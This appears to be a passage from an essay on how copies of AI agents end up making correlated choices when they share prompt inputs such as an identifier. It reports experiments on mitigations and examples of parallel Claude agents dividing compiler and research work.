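In the shared-policy view, the identifier makes p vary. Averaged over identifiers, GPT-6 Sol joins with probability 0.36, but for any particular identifier its p is close to 0 or 1. When four copies read the same identifier, the loss implies a correlation of about 0.88 between their choices, although their samplers are independent. Independent seeds make the draws independent given the prompt, but they can't change a choice that the prompt has already settled. A line of text can therefore act as a shared seed without anyone intending it to. A copy that noticed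 this would have good grounds for mirrored choice, even without shared random numbers.

Whether the effect does harm depends on the game. If players in a stag hunt were inclined to randomise in this way, a shared identifier would lead them to make the same choice, while private identifiers would cause mismatches.

Using different models may not remove the correlation between choices. Given the same identifier and target, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice in 91 to 95 percent of cases, compared with the 53 percent expected if they had chosen independently. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed models.

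### Getting independent choices back

Telling agents to choose at random reduces the harm from a shared identifier but does not remove it. Ezaki and colleagues instructed each agent to join with probability one third, independently of the others. Groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous 61 percent of the time for GPT-6 Sol and 69 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with an expected 18 and 40 percent. The identifier raised the loss by 0.12 and 0.06 respectively, compared with 0.17 for both models without the instruction. With the instruction but no identifier, GPT-6 Sol joined only 3 percent of the time and Gemini never did, so the identifier had been supplying variation that the models could not produce when asked.

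Renaming the field from "agent_id" to "record_id" also weakened the effect, perhaps because it seems more natural for an agent to base its choice on its own number than on a record's. With a shared record number, GPT-6 Sol's groups were still unanimous 59 percent of the time, while Gemini mostly stopped joining. When agents saw both their own identifier and a shared record number, they used their own, and the loss stayed near the level for private identifiers. An operator who can't remove a shared number from a prompt could therefore add a private one.

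Private random numbers worked best, since all three models followed them exactly. If the agents shared a number, they would presumably go back to choosing alike. Each agent needs its own new number for every decision.

These experiments used groups of four, single decisions and mostly one wording of the prompt, and the rules did not always carry over. For instance, the threshold models followed their rule much less closely when the target was one half. The thresholds may change with the next model release, but the need to check which inputs copies share does not depend on them.

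### Parallel agents doing the same work

Agents that share a workspace can run into the same trouble. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at Anthropic in early 2026 in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Nobody assigned the work, and each agent usually picked the "next most obvious" problem, so copies were likely to pick the same one.

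At first, a simple lock kept agents from working on the same task. An agent claimed a task by writing a file to the shared code repository, and if two agents claimed the same one, the repository's software made the later agent choose again. The lock broke the symmetry by order of arrival, which wasn't possible for Angluin's processors because they acted in step. There were hundreds of separate failing tests, so the later agent had plenty of other work to choose from.

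The method stopped working when the agents started compiling the Linux kernel, which is one very large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Part of the problem was that they had nothing else to work on, which more randomness in the agents would not have changed. Carlini solved it by having GCC, an established compiler, handle a randomly chosen majority of the kernel's files. The new compiler handled the rest, so agents met different bugs in different files. Because the test program supplied the randomness, the agents did not need to reason differently from one another.

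Carlini used randomness to save time on tests. Each agent could run a random 1 or 10 percent of them. This sample stayed the same for that agent but differed between machines, so an agent could tell whether its own changes had broken something while the team still covered all the tests.

In another project, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on an alignment research problem. To keep them from pursuing nearly identical ideas, it gave each a slightly different, deliberately vague starting point, suggesting interpretability tools to one and reweighting the training data to another. The copies could also share findings on a forum, but the different prompts separated their work before they had anything to share.
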